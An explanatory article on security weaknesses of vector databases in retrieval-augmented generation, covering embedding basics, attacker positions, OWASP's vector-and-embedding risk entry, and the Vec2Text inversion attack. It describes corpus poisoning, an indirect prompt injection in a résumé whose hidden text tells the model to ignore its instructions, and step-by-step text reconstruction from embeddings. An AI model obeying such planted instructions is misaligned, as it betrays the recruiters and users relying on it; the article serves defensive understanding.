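# Security weaknesses of vector databases and embeddings in retrieval-augmented generation

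## How retrieval-augmented generation stores and finds text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for each question, and a language model answers from them. A language model on its own answers using only the information stored in its numerical parameters during training, and these stay fixed once training ends. RAG adds a searchable collection of documents, called the knowledge base, which its owner can extend or correct without retraining the model. Companies use RAG to let chatbots answer from manuals, contracts, support tickets and other private text that public models were not trained on.

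Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they connected a language model to an index of Wikipedia. In one test, human judges compared 452 pairs of machine-written quiz clues. They rated the RAG system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the clue from a model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. The basic design has changed little since, although Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stack*, distinguish fixed pipelines, which run the same steps for every question, from agentic ones, in which a language model decides when to search and whether to search again. The steps below occur in both.

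### From document to stored vectors

When a company loads its travel policy into an internal assistant, the software first cuts the policy into chunks, passages that it will store and retrieve as single units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million non-overlapping chunks of 100 words each. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Retrieval*, the default chunk size is 800 tokens, and each chunk repeats the last 400 tokens of the one before. (A token is the unit in which language models process text, often a word or a piece of one.) At those settings, a 4,000-token travel policy becomes nine chunks, and most of its text is stored twice.

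Chunk size is a compromise. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overlong chunk obscures its central idea, while a very short one can split up the meaning. For example, the sentence "this limit does not apply in Norway" is useless in a chunk that doesn't include the limit itself.

Next, a neural network called an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, or vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meaning get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide produce 1,536 or 3,072 by default, regardless of input length, and the small model run on laptops in *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) produces 384. The individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Training makes the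 vectors useful by moving those of a question and a matching passage closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart.

The software then writes the result to a vector database, which stores embeddings and finds those closest to a query. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), the database keeps each embedding alongside its source text and any labels that a search might filter on, such as a date, department or owner. A readable copy of the chunk is therefore usually stored with the vector. Deleting a document does not always take effect at once. OpenAI warns that searches of its vector stores may return content from a file for a short period after its removal.

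### Scoring chunks against a question

An employee now asks the assistant how much a hotel room may cost. The system turns the question into a vector too, with the same embedding model or a partner trained alongside it, and scores stored chunks against it. The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the chunk's. The dot product q · d multiplies the two vectors' numbers position by position and adds up the results. ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

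A toy store with three numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. The query is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Every vector in the example has length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the cosine equals the dot product. (OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 as well.)

| Chunk | Vector | Dot product with the query | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.48 |
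| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

Top-k retrieval returns the k chunks with the highest scores. With k = 2, the toy vector store returns A and B. With k = 3, it also returns C, which has nothing in common with the query, because top-k retrieval sets no minimum score. Developers can add one. For example, OpenAI's service accepts a score threshold between 0 and 1, and returns up to ten results by default.

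Scores from a real model are less clear-cut. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", OpenAI reports a cosine of 0.65 for a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969, 0.43 for one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon, and 0.28 for one about eating a delicious moon cake. Counting shared words reverses the order, with the moon cake sentence first and the best answer scoring zero. The main attraction of embeddings over keyword search is that they can find relevant text that shares no words with the question.

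### Why the search is approximate

With only three chunks, software can score every one. The computation grows in proportion to the number of chunks, and with a million chunks, each represented by 1,536 numbers, a single question takes about 1.5 billion multiplications. Large systems therefore build an index, a data structure that lets a search skip most of the chunks. The search then returns approximate nearest neighbours, which are very likely, but not certain, to be the closest chunks. Recall is the share of the true k closest chunks that the search finds, so finding nine of the true ten gives a recall of 0.9.

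*Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced the standard index, the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW). It links each vector to a limited number of neighbours and arranges the vectors in layers. Every vector appears in the bottom layer, and a random draw decides how many higher layers it also appears in. The odds fall sharply with each layer, so the top layers hold few vectors, joined by long links. A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to the linked vector nearest the query. When no neighbour is nearer than the current vector, the search drops a layer and continues from there. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates found so far and returns the top k. The work grows roughly with the logarithm of the store's size, so a store ten times larger needs only a few more steps. The other common family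 of indexes sorts the vectors into groups in advance and scans only the groups nearest the query.

*Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (Lin, 2024) measured when HNSW is worth using instead of exact search. Below 100,000 documents, the two ran at about the same speed. On the largest collection, of nearly 15 million documents, exact search handled 2.6 queries a second and HNSW handled 56. HNSW lowered ranking quality there by 0.015 from 0.415, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its index took 76 minutes to build, compared with 10 for the plain list. Lin also cites a talk by Chroma, which sells a vector database, saying that most of its customers have between several hundred thousand and several million vectors, so many real stores are large enough to benefit. The approximation probably matters little for security, because a chunk very close to the query will nearly always be retrieved,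 even if an attacker wrote it.

### From chunks to an answer

Some systems first pass the results through a reranker, a second model that compares each candidate with the question and reorders the list. The software then pastes the text of the top-ranked chunks into a prompt, together with the question and the developer's instructions. The language model never receives the vectors. OpenAI's sample prompt begins with instructions to answer a question from the article below and to write "I don't know" if the answer is missing. The article and the question come next, and only quotation marks separate the article from the instructions around it.

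*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process as y = F(q, R(q, D), P). The language model F produces the answer y from the query q, the chunks R(q, D) that the retriever R picks from the knowledge base D, and the instruction prompt P. The user supplies q and the developer supplies P. The chunks come from the documents in D, which in a large organisation may have been written by thousands of people, including outsiders.

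Retrieved text influences the answer but does not fully determine it, because the model also draws on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that, on a standard set of factual questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

### What similarity leaves out

The cosine formula uses only the two vectors being compared, so it does not account for whether a text is true, who wrote it, or whether the person asking is allowed to see it.

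Similarity is a good stand-in for relevance, but the two are not quite the same, as *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) argues. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues built pairs of passages that differed in one respect at a time, and found that embedding models favour short passages, early mentions of the subject, repeated names and exact spellings. In one example, which asked who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a passage that repeated the title three times but named no publisher outscored one that named Ubisoft.

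Embedding models can struggle to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested embedding models and rerankers on an opening statement with four possible continuations, one true and three with a single small error. The embedding models typically gave the true continuation the highest score in 25–35% of cases, while guessing would achieve 25%. The general language models they were derived from scored 60–70%. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because the paper scored them on the probability they assigned to each continuation, which is close to their training task. This does not change the embedding models' near-chance result.

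In a follow-up test, Wu and colleagues took the best of the embedding models and raised the number of candidates from four to 1,000 by adding sentences from other questions. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. A random pick from 1,000 would be right 0.1% of the time, so although Wu and colleagues treat the decline as serious, the model probably still finds the right topic easily and then more or less guesses among the near-identical versions. If so, a planted document that closely resembles a genuine one could be retrieved in its place.

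Similarity search does not check whether a user may read a chunk, so another part of the system has to. Suppose chunk B in the toy store belongs to a confidential memo. It scores 0.48 whether the chief executive or an intern sends the query. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) notes that FAISS, a widely used similarity-search library from Meta, does not track who owns a document or who may add one, and leaves both to the surrounding system. The usual remedy is a metadata filter, which limits a search to chunks with certain labels, such as an owner or an access level. The filter protects B only if someone labelled B correctly and every search applies it.

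### Three attacker positions

What an attacker can gain depends mostly on where they stand relative to the store.

One kind of attacker obtains stored vectors, perhaps from a leaked backup or an exposed server. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, a risk entry from a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists loose access rules, missing encryption and poor audit logs among the likely causes. If the source text is stored with the vectors, the attacker can read it directly. Otherwise, how much the attacker learns depends on embedding inversion, the reconstruction of all or part of a text from its embedding. Some designs rely on keeping text and vectors apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose sending only embeddings to remote indexes so that the words stay on the user's device, though they acknowledge that this has its own risks.

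Even without inversion, a thief who has the same embedding model can test guesses about the stored text. In FINOS's example, the thief embeds the phrase "Company A to acquire Company B" and checks whether anything in the store lies close to it. OpenAI's guide says customers may share their embeddings online because they own them, but ownership does not determine what a stranger could learn from the vectors.

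Other attackers have only black-box access, meaning that they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the models or the store. They might get the assistant to repeat the chunks in its prompt. They might also try membership inference, which aims to establish whether a particular document is in the knowledge base. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a game. A coin toss decides whether a document comes from inside or outside the knowledge base, and the attacker sees the document, a query and the system's answer, then guesses which. The system is private in this sense if no attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. In a hospital, learning that a named patient's record is among those for a certain treatment would reveal the diagnosis. Where several tenants (separate customers or groups) share one database and a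 filter is missing, even an ordinary question can bring back someone else's text.

An attacker in the remaining position can add documents, for example by uploading a file to a shared folder or editing a wiki page that the assistant indexes. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) treats write access without the ability to read or delete as the realistic case. This attacker can attempt corpus poisoning, which means adding or altering documents so that retrieval returns what the attacker wants. According to Mu and colleagues, the planted text must score high enough to be retrieved and must then mislead the model once it is in the prompt.

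An attacker who can guess what people will ask can write a chunk that ranks highly without knowing what the store already holds, because a chunk's score depends only on its own text and the question. In the toy store with k = 2, any new chunk that scores above 0.48 pushes B out of the results, and a chunk at (0.6, 0.8, 0) would score a perfect 1 and come first. An attacker who also has a copy of the embedding model can calculate which changes of wording raise the score.

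The planted text can be a false fact, or it can be an instruction that the language model then follows, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. The prompt that contains this instruction may well also contain private chunks, so an attacker who can only write to the knowledge base may still be able to extract documents from it. An employee can often both question the company's assistant and write the documents that it searches.

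## OWASP's decision to list vector and embedding weaknesses

Since November 2024, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has grouped stolen vectors, leaks between customers and planted documents in a single entry of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, a widely used list of AI security risks. They share an entry although they involve different attackers and call for different defences. OWASP is an online community, led by a US nonprofit foundation, that provides free guidance and tools for writing secure software. Developers and security teams use its top-ten lists to decide what to check first.

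OWASP's general list of application risks draws on records of real flaws. Its 2021 edition used data from more than 40 partner organisations, according to OWASP's press release for the 2025 LLM list (OWASP, 2024). According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the LLM list instead relied at first on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, and the project did not have enough recorded incidents to influence the ranking until 2026.

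### Retrieval in the 2023 list

OWASP's LLM project began in May 2023. Its roadmap for the second version dates the first list to August of that year and a revision to October (OWASP, 2024). None of the ten entries dealt specifically with retrieval, although two covered parts of the problem.

Prompt injection ranked first. In a slide summary of the October revision, OWASP (2023) included indirect injections, which would cover a wiki page with hidden instructions for the company assistant. Sensitive information disclosure ranked sixth and concerned confidential data that a model reveals in its responses. This would cover an assistant that answers an intern with a quote from the chief executive's memo, but not a thief who copies the vector store without querying the model.

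A false statement planted in a knowledge base had no obvious place in OWASP's 2023 list. It contains no instructions, so it hardly counts as prompt injection. The third entry, on training data poisoning, covered tampering with the text that a model learns from, and OWASP (2023) named Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), WebText and books among the sources. Editing a page that an assistant searches doesn't change that training text. The full text of the entry, OWASP's *LLM03*, used the word "embedding" to mean a step in training, the conversion of text into numbers from which a language model can learn.

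### From 34 proposals to one entry

Under the roadmap, volunteers would vote on the existing entries, propose new ones, vote on those, merge similar proposals and rank what was left, all between April and October 2024. By June there were 34 candidates, a few of them rewrites of existing entries. In the project's June newsletter, OWASP (2024) described three that bear directly on vector stores:

- "RAG & Fine tuning", on broken safety and alignment, outdated information, data poisoning, synchronisation and access control. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.)
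- "Embedding Inversion", on extracting sensitive data from embeddings.
- "Unauthorized Access and Entitlement Violations", on systems that fail to enforce access controls.

Contributors first proposed these three subjects as separate problems. The newsletter grouped the RAG proposal under alignment, safety and trust, apart from the other two. The published entry covers all three.

In July, OWASP (2024) reported that agents and RAG had figured prominently in the first round of voting. By September the project had narrowed the candidates to 13. In that month's newsletter, its editor, Krishna Sankar, asked readers to vote for one of them, a draft first called "Model Augmentation Vulns" and later renamed "RetrievalAugmentedGeneration" (OWASP, 2024). Sankar expected the entry to expand to other ways of adapting a model once those became mainstream.

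Voting and merging reduced 34 proposals to 12 candidates for the final ballot. Voters could choose ten, and OWASP (2024) set a deadline of October 15. This final vote was a weak test compared with the earlier cut, since a candidate only had to stay out of the bottom two. The October newsletter called backdoor attacks, in which someone hides a trigger in a model during training, a key new entry alongside RAG, but the published list has no separate entry for them.

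That list came out on November 19, 2024. OWASP had apparently renamed the RAG candidate again, because the eighth entry was "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". The published text still has traces of the older draft. It introduces RAG as a "model adaptation technique", and the first work it cites is about RAG and fine-tuning. This history probably explains why the entry, despite its title, covers several issues that have little to do with vectors.

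### Popularity as a reason

In the press release, OWASP says it added the entry because the community had asked for guidance on securing RAG and other methods that use embeddings, which had become core practices. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, Wilson called the entry the biggest development in the new list and a "must-add", and said some form of RAG was by then the default design for companies' LLM applications.

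Both reasons concern how many people use the technology, not how often it fails, and neither Wilson nor the press release cited an incident involving vectors or embeddings. By contrast, OWASP justified the other new entry of 2025, on leaked system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), partly by pointing to real exploits and recent incidents. Wilson also argued that supply chain risks had risen to third because poisoned models and tainted datasets had already caused damage.

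Popularity is still relevant, because a flaw in a design that most companies use can do more harm than a worse flaw in a rare one, and developers who ask for guidance presumably lack it. But the list both explains unfamiliar risks and, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, ranks them by how critical they are. Demand for guidance is a good reason to write the entry but a much weaker reason to rank it above misinformation, which came ninth. Commercial interest may also have contributed to the demand, since all 11 of the project's first sponsors sold security products or services. However, OWASP describes the project as industry-neutral, and nothing in its account suggests that sponsors chose the entries.

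### What the entry contains

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers weaknesses in how a system generates, stores or retrieves vectors and embeddings. An attacker might exploit these weaknesses to insert harmful content, manipulate the model's output or read sensitive information. OWASP lists five risks, which the table compares with the rest of the 2025 list. The last two columns are an interpretation of OWASP's descriptions, which do not sort the risks this way.

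| Risk in LLM08:2025 | Does it need an attacker? | Closest other entries in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access and data leakage | No, a badly set permission is enough | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Leaks between users or tenants, and conflicting knowledge | No | Sensitive information disclosure; misinformation |
| Embedding inversion | Yes | Sensitive information disclosure, in part |
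| Data poisoning | Usually | Data and model poisoning; prompt injection |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | No | None |

The second risk combines two unrelated problems. One is data leaking between tenants that share a database. The other is conflicting information, where sources contradict each other or the model relies on what it learned in training when a retrieved passage has newer information. Contradictory versions of a travel policy are a nuisance that can occur in any document collection. An attacker could create such a contradiction on purpose, but that would be poisoning, which OWASP lists separately.

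The fifth risk has even less to do with security. OWASP warns that adding retrieval can make a model more accurate but less empathetic. In its example, a user feels overwhelmed by student debt. Without retrieval, the model gives a sympathetic answer that suggests repayment plans based on income. With retrieval, its advice is to pay off the loans quickly and spend less. This advice is probably worse for someone short of money, though OWASP treats the difference as a loss of tone in an otherwise correct answer. The problem involves no attacker, and a company would find it by testing the quality of its answers.

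The other two scenarios do describe security failures. In one, a job applicant submits a résumé with hidden white-on-white text instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend the candidate. The screening system stores the résumé, and when a recruiter later asks about the applicant's qualifications, the model follows the hidden instructions. This is indirect prompt injection, and it would work just as well without vectors, for example if the recruiter pasted the résumé straight into a chatbot. In the other scenario, business information leaks between groups that share a vector database.

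OWASP's countermeasures come in four groups:

- Access control: fine-grained permissions, and strict partitions between the data of different groups.
- Validation: regular checks of the knowledge base for hidden code and poisoned data, and acceptance of data only from trusted, verified sources.
- Review of combined data: a check whenever data from different sources come together, with labels that determine who may see what.
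- Monitoring: logs of every retrieval that nobody can alter afterwards.

Most of this advice is sensible but rather general. Accepting only trusted sources can't help the recruiter, whose applicants are strangers. For that case OWASP suggests software that ignores formatting and detects hidden text, which would catch the white lettering but not an instruction in ordinary black type. Access control makes theft less likely, but OWASP proposes no countermeasure specific to inversion, such as encrypting the vectors or adding noise to them, that would make stolen embeddings less useful.

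The support for the five risks is uneven as well. OWASP cites eight works, of which two are research papers on embedding inversion and three concern poisoning. Two of the poisoning sources cover the same attack, ConfusedPilot, in which an attacker plants documents where a workplace assistant will find them. The other three works deal with RAG in general, conflicting knowledge and measuring answer quality. OWASP cites nothing on unauthorised access or leaks between tenants, so readers can't judge from the entry how often they happen.

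### One entry or several

LLM08 overlaps most visibly with OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, whose definition covers manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data". A developer who finds a planted document in a vector database could file it under either entry. A workable boundary would assign data that changes the model itself to LLM04 and data that the model only reads when it answers to LLM08, but the word "embedding" in LLM04's definition blurs that boundary. OWASP probably carried the word over from the 2023 entry on training data, where it meant a step in training, not a store of documents.

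Critics could argue that the contents of LLM08 belong under other entries. Prompt injection would cover the résumé with instructions hidden in white text, sensitive information disclosure would cover leaks and inversion, and data and model poisoning would cover false documents. Most entries on the list name something that goes wrong, but LLM08 names a component, which can fail in unrelated ways. A defence against a thief who copies a backup does nothing about an applicant who hides white text in a résumé, and the reverse is also true. The title is also too narrow for the entry's contents, because a RAG system that searches by keyword has no embeddings but can still retrieve a planted document or show a user the wrong customer's file.

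The project had considered this approach for leaks of system instructions, the subject of a neighbouring entry. In the July newsletter, Sankar suggested covering them in three existing entries, on prompt injection, information disclosure and output handling, but OWASP gave them their own entry.

A separate entry saves people responsible for a vector database from having to collect advice from three or four places, most of it written with the model in mind. The fixes also belong to a different part of the system. Better training of the language model will not add a missing metadata filter, and a model that receives another customer's chunk cannot reliably detect the mistake. IronCore Labs, which sells encryption for embeddings, welcomed the 2025 list for covering how companies use models as well as the models themselves. The chief executive of Securiti, one of the sponsors, made a similar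 point in OWASP's press release. Both firms benefit when customers worry about data, but their observation is correct, and the 2023 list had neglected vector databases.

Embedding inversion is the hardest of the five risks to fit under another entry in OWASP's list. An attacker needs only the vectors and some way of decoding them, without a language model, a prompt or an answer. OWASP could cover inversion under sensitive information disclosure, alongside chatbots that repeat personal data, but a developer who believed that embeddings were unreadable would then be less likely to come across the warning. How much that matters depends on how well inversion works.

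An entry organized around a component seems reasonable if the only goal is to prevent as many mistakes as possible. OWASP could have improved this one by dropping reduced empathy and conflicting knowledge from its risks and by defining the boundary with LLM04 (data and model poisoning). The overlap is more of a problem for counting incidents, because whoever sorts the records has to decide whether a planted document belongs under LLM04 or LLM08 (vector and embedding weaknesses).

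### The 2026 ranking

OWASP began counting in the next edition. OWASP (2026) dates that edition to August 3, 2026, and says hundreds of experts worked on it. The entry kept its name and became LLM09:2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing, says the entry's scope did not change.

SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, describes the entry as covering the technology behind RAG, semantic search and AI memory (the notes an assistant keeps between conversations). Attackers could poison search results, extract information, or exploit data that the operator has not separated properly. In a database with several tenants, they might infer things about other customers' documents even when authentication is in place. Membership inference would be an example.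 This inference risk is more specific than anything in the 2025 text, which described one group's data appearing in another group's results.

News outlets report different orders for the list, and the table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* is almost certainly wrong. It puts "Vector and Memory Flaws" seventh and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing power) tenth, but the article's text says that unbounded consumption rose four places and that improper output handling fell to tenth. Invicti and SC Media give identical orders, with vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, and the positions reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* agree with theirs.

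To produce the new ranking, the project collected 7,714 incidents. ReversingLabs reports that they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that the project built classifiers to sort them. About 14% lacked enough detail to sort, leaving 6,639. OWASP then gave the practitioners' vote a weight of about 75% and the incident data about 25%. In the September announcement (OWASP, 2026), Wilson describes this as a test of the community's expertise against real events.

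The practitioner vote and the incident data sometimes disagreed sharply. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which is in second place.

These results show that OWASP did not just take a weighted average of the two rankings. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, its average would be 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which would put it behind sensitive information disclosure. Prompt injection finished first, so the project must have combined something other than ranks, such as the size of each entry's lead, or adjusted the outcome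 by judgement.

Neither OWASP's announcement nor the coverage by Invicti, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine gives the number of incidents assigned to vector and embedding weaknesses, so readers can conclude little from the entry's fall from eighth to ninth. Unbounded consumption and misinformation moved above it, while improper output handling dropped below it. Misinformation rose because of the incident data, so the vector entry might well have stayed eighth if OWASP had used the vote alone.

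Even a low count would be hard to interpret, because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named software products. They would include a bug in a vector database, but usually not a missing filter in one company's internal assistant, and a company may never find out that someone has copied its vectors. A classifier could also assign an attack on retrieval to several entries other than LLM09. Invicti's summary, for example, includes malicious instructions in a RAG knowledge base under prompt injection, and retrieved policy text under hidden context exposure, the new name for the entry on system prompts.

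OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to teams working hard to prevent them, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible for the best-known weakness of language models, but the count could also be low because the danger is smaller than practitioners believe. OWASP's explanation would be harder to defend for vector stores, since OWASP said in 2024 that it added the entry because people running them were still asking for guidance.

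## Vec2Text: reconstructing text from its embedding

Developers who think of embeddings as unreadable are in effect treating them like one-way hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short string of characters that nobody can practically reverse, which is why websites store hashes of passwords instead of the passwords. An embedding looks just as meaningless to a human reader. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) described the temptation to regard embeddings as safer to share than text because each is "simply a vector of real numbers".

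Embeddings protect text less well than hashes protect passwords. Changing one letter of a password changes its whole hash, so a nearly correct guess looks as wrong as a random one. Embeddings are useful because similar texts have similar embeddings, but this also lets a thief who tests a guess see how close it is. Vec2Text, the best-known inversion attack, uses that feedback to improve its guess over many rounds. In 2023 it recovered 92% of short passages word for word, though its success rate falls steeply as texts get longer.

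### From loose words to whole sentences

Song and Raghunathan's main attack needs only black-box access to the embedding model. The attacker embeds many public sentences, then trains a network to predict from a vector which words the sentence contained. Song and Raghunathan tested this on 100,000 sentences from books, using four embedding models. The better of two versions achieved F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.74. F1 combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of original words that the attack finds. Training the network on Wikipedia instead of other books lowered the scores only slightly, to between 0.52 and 0.72, so the attacker doesn't need text of the same kind as the victim's.

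The output was an unordered set of words. Li, Xu and Song (2023) point out in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* that the words "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" do not reveal who likes whom. They ran the same kind of attack on chat messages and text from Wikipedia, and it recovered mostly common words such as "to" and "my". It found fewer than 3% of named entities, such as people and places.

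Li and colleagues' own attack generates a sentence. They put the embedding in the position of the first token and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict each word from the embedding and the preceding words. The attack recovered about 40% of the named entities in the chat messages and about 15% in the Wikipedia text. One version, given the embedding of a message by someone who loved plants and hiking, produced "I am an environmentalist also. I love plants and have a love for hiking."

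The attack had more trouble recovering exact names. For a question about the population of Fresno, seven of ten reconstructions missed the city's name. The attack generates its sentence in a single pass and never checks whether that sentence's embedding matches the original one.

### Guess, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, added that check. Their method, Vec2Text, treats inversion as a search for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the stolen one:

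x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen embedding, φ is the embedding model, and x̂ is the best of the candidate texts x. If the cosine is exactly 1, x̂ is almost certainly the original text, because different texts very rarely share an embedding.

Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens. Vec2Text instead uses two trained networks, one for the first guess and one for corrections:

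1. The first network turns the stolen embedding into a guess at the text.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets the guess's own embedding back.
3. Software subtracts the guess's embedding from the stolen one, which gives the size and direction of the error.
4. The second network takes both embeddings, the difference between them and the wording of the guess, and generates a corrected text.
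5. The process repeats from step 2 with the corrected text, for up to 50 rounds.

In one example, the stolen embedding represents a sentence from Wikipedia about Nabo Gass, a German artist. Every guess got the name right, and the other details improved as follows:

| Guess | Date of birth | Birthplace | Occupation | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
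| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The fourth guess adds a comma to the third and matches the original exactly. The second guess already scores 0.99 despite having the wrong birthday and town, so an attacker who stops at a high score may still have false details.

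Training the two networks requires many texts with their embeddings, which an attacker can produce by embedding public text. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million 70-token passages with OpenAI's model at $35 in 2023. They ran the first network on the training passages, embedded its guesses, and trained the second network to turn each guess into the true passage. Each network has about 235 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current language models. The slowest took about two days to train on four graphics cards.

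Two side experiments indicate that nearly all of the method's success comes from being able to query the embedding model repeatedly. When Morris and colleagues trained a version of the second network that never received the embedding of its latest guess, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal version. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. Starting from random tokens, the attack recovered 50.0% of texts after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from the first network's output.

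The strongest setting also uses beam search, which keeps several candidate texts instead of one. With a width of eight, the largest that Morris and colleagues tried, each round generates eight corrections of each of eight candidates and keeps the eight closest to the stolen embedding. That takes up to 3,200 queries over 50 rounds. At the 2023 price, the queries for a 32-token text would cost about one cent.

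### Recovery rates by length

Morris and colleagues attacked two embedding models, Google's openly available GTR-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. For GTR-base, they trained Vec2Text on five million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. For text-embedding-ada-002, they trained separate versions for texts of up to 32 and up to 128 tokens, using MS MARCO, a collection of passages from web pages. The table gives the share of unseen texts from the same collections that the attack recovered exactly.

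| Embedding model | Average length in tokens | First guess only | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 31.8 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 80.9 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The widely cited 92% exact-recovery rate is the best result from the easiest setting, with short texts of a kind that the attack had trained on. Against the commercial model, the attack exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of the same length and 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. An inexact reconstruction can still reveal a lot. At about 81 tokens, the overlap between recovered and original tokens, ignoring order, was 84 on a scale of 0 to 100.

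Text length again made a large difference on collections that the attack had not trained on. The attack exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words two texts share, was 95.5 for these questions and 14.5 for news articles cut to 128 tokens. The token overlap for the news articles was still 51.5, which is often enough to identify the subject but not enough to trust any one reconstructed sentence.

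The test closest to a real privacy breach used hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database. The original release had no names, so Morris and colleagues used a version with fake names inserted. They cut each note to 32 tokens, kept only notes that contained a name, and embedded them with GTR-base. Vec2Text recovered 89% of full names and 26% of the shortened notes in full. Its first guess alone recovered 11% of full names.

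Some of the attack's errors would matter to a reader of the notes. It turned the surname Arntson into Arpson, and it did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic". Someone with these reconstructions would usually know who the patient was, but couldn't always rely on the clinical details. The notes were artificially short, and a name in the middle of a full-length chunk would presumably be harder to recover.

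Most RAG chunks are far longer than any text in these experiments. OpenAI's default chunk is 800 tokens, more than six times the longest text Morris and colleagues tested, and they acknowledge that they did not investigate such lengths.

### Does the text fit in the vector?

Encoding one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000), so 32 tokens take about 480 bits. A GTR-base embedding has 768 numbers, which at 32 bits each occupy 24,576 bits, about 51 times as much as the text. *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (The Gradient, 2024), by Vec2Text lead author Jack Morris, gives the 24,576-bit figure in discussing whether perfect reconstruction might be possible.

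The calculation removes one reason for thinking that inversion must fail, but it doesn't prove that inversion can succeed. An embedding model that gave every text the same vector would also use 24,576 bits, and nobody could recover any text from that vector. A model could also give all paraphrases of a sentence the same vector, which would suit a search engine but hide the exact wording. Morris explains that the layers of a neural network can keep or lose information about the input but never add any, and some layers certainly lose it. Only experiments can establish whether enough is left. Morris and colleagues never saw two different texts with the same embedding in their experiments. This finding and the 92% recovery rate are much better evidence that inversion can succeed than the bit count is.

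The calculation does set an upper limit of about 1,640 tokens, beyond which there are more possible texts than possible 768-number vectors, so some texts must share a vector. Ordinary prose is more predictable than random tokens, which raises the limit in practice, but the last digits of each number in the vector probably hold little usable information, which lowers it.

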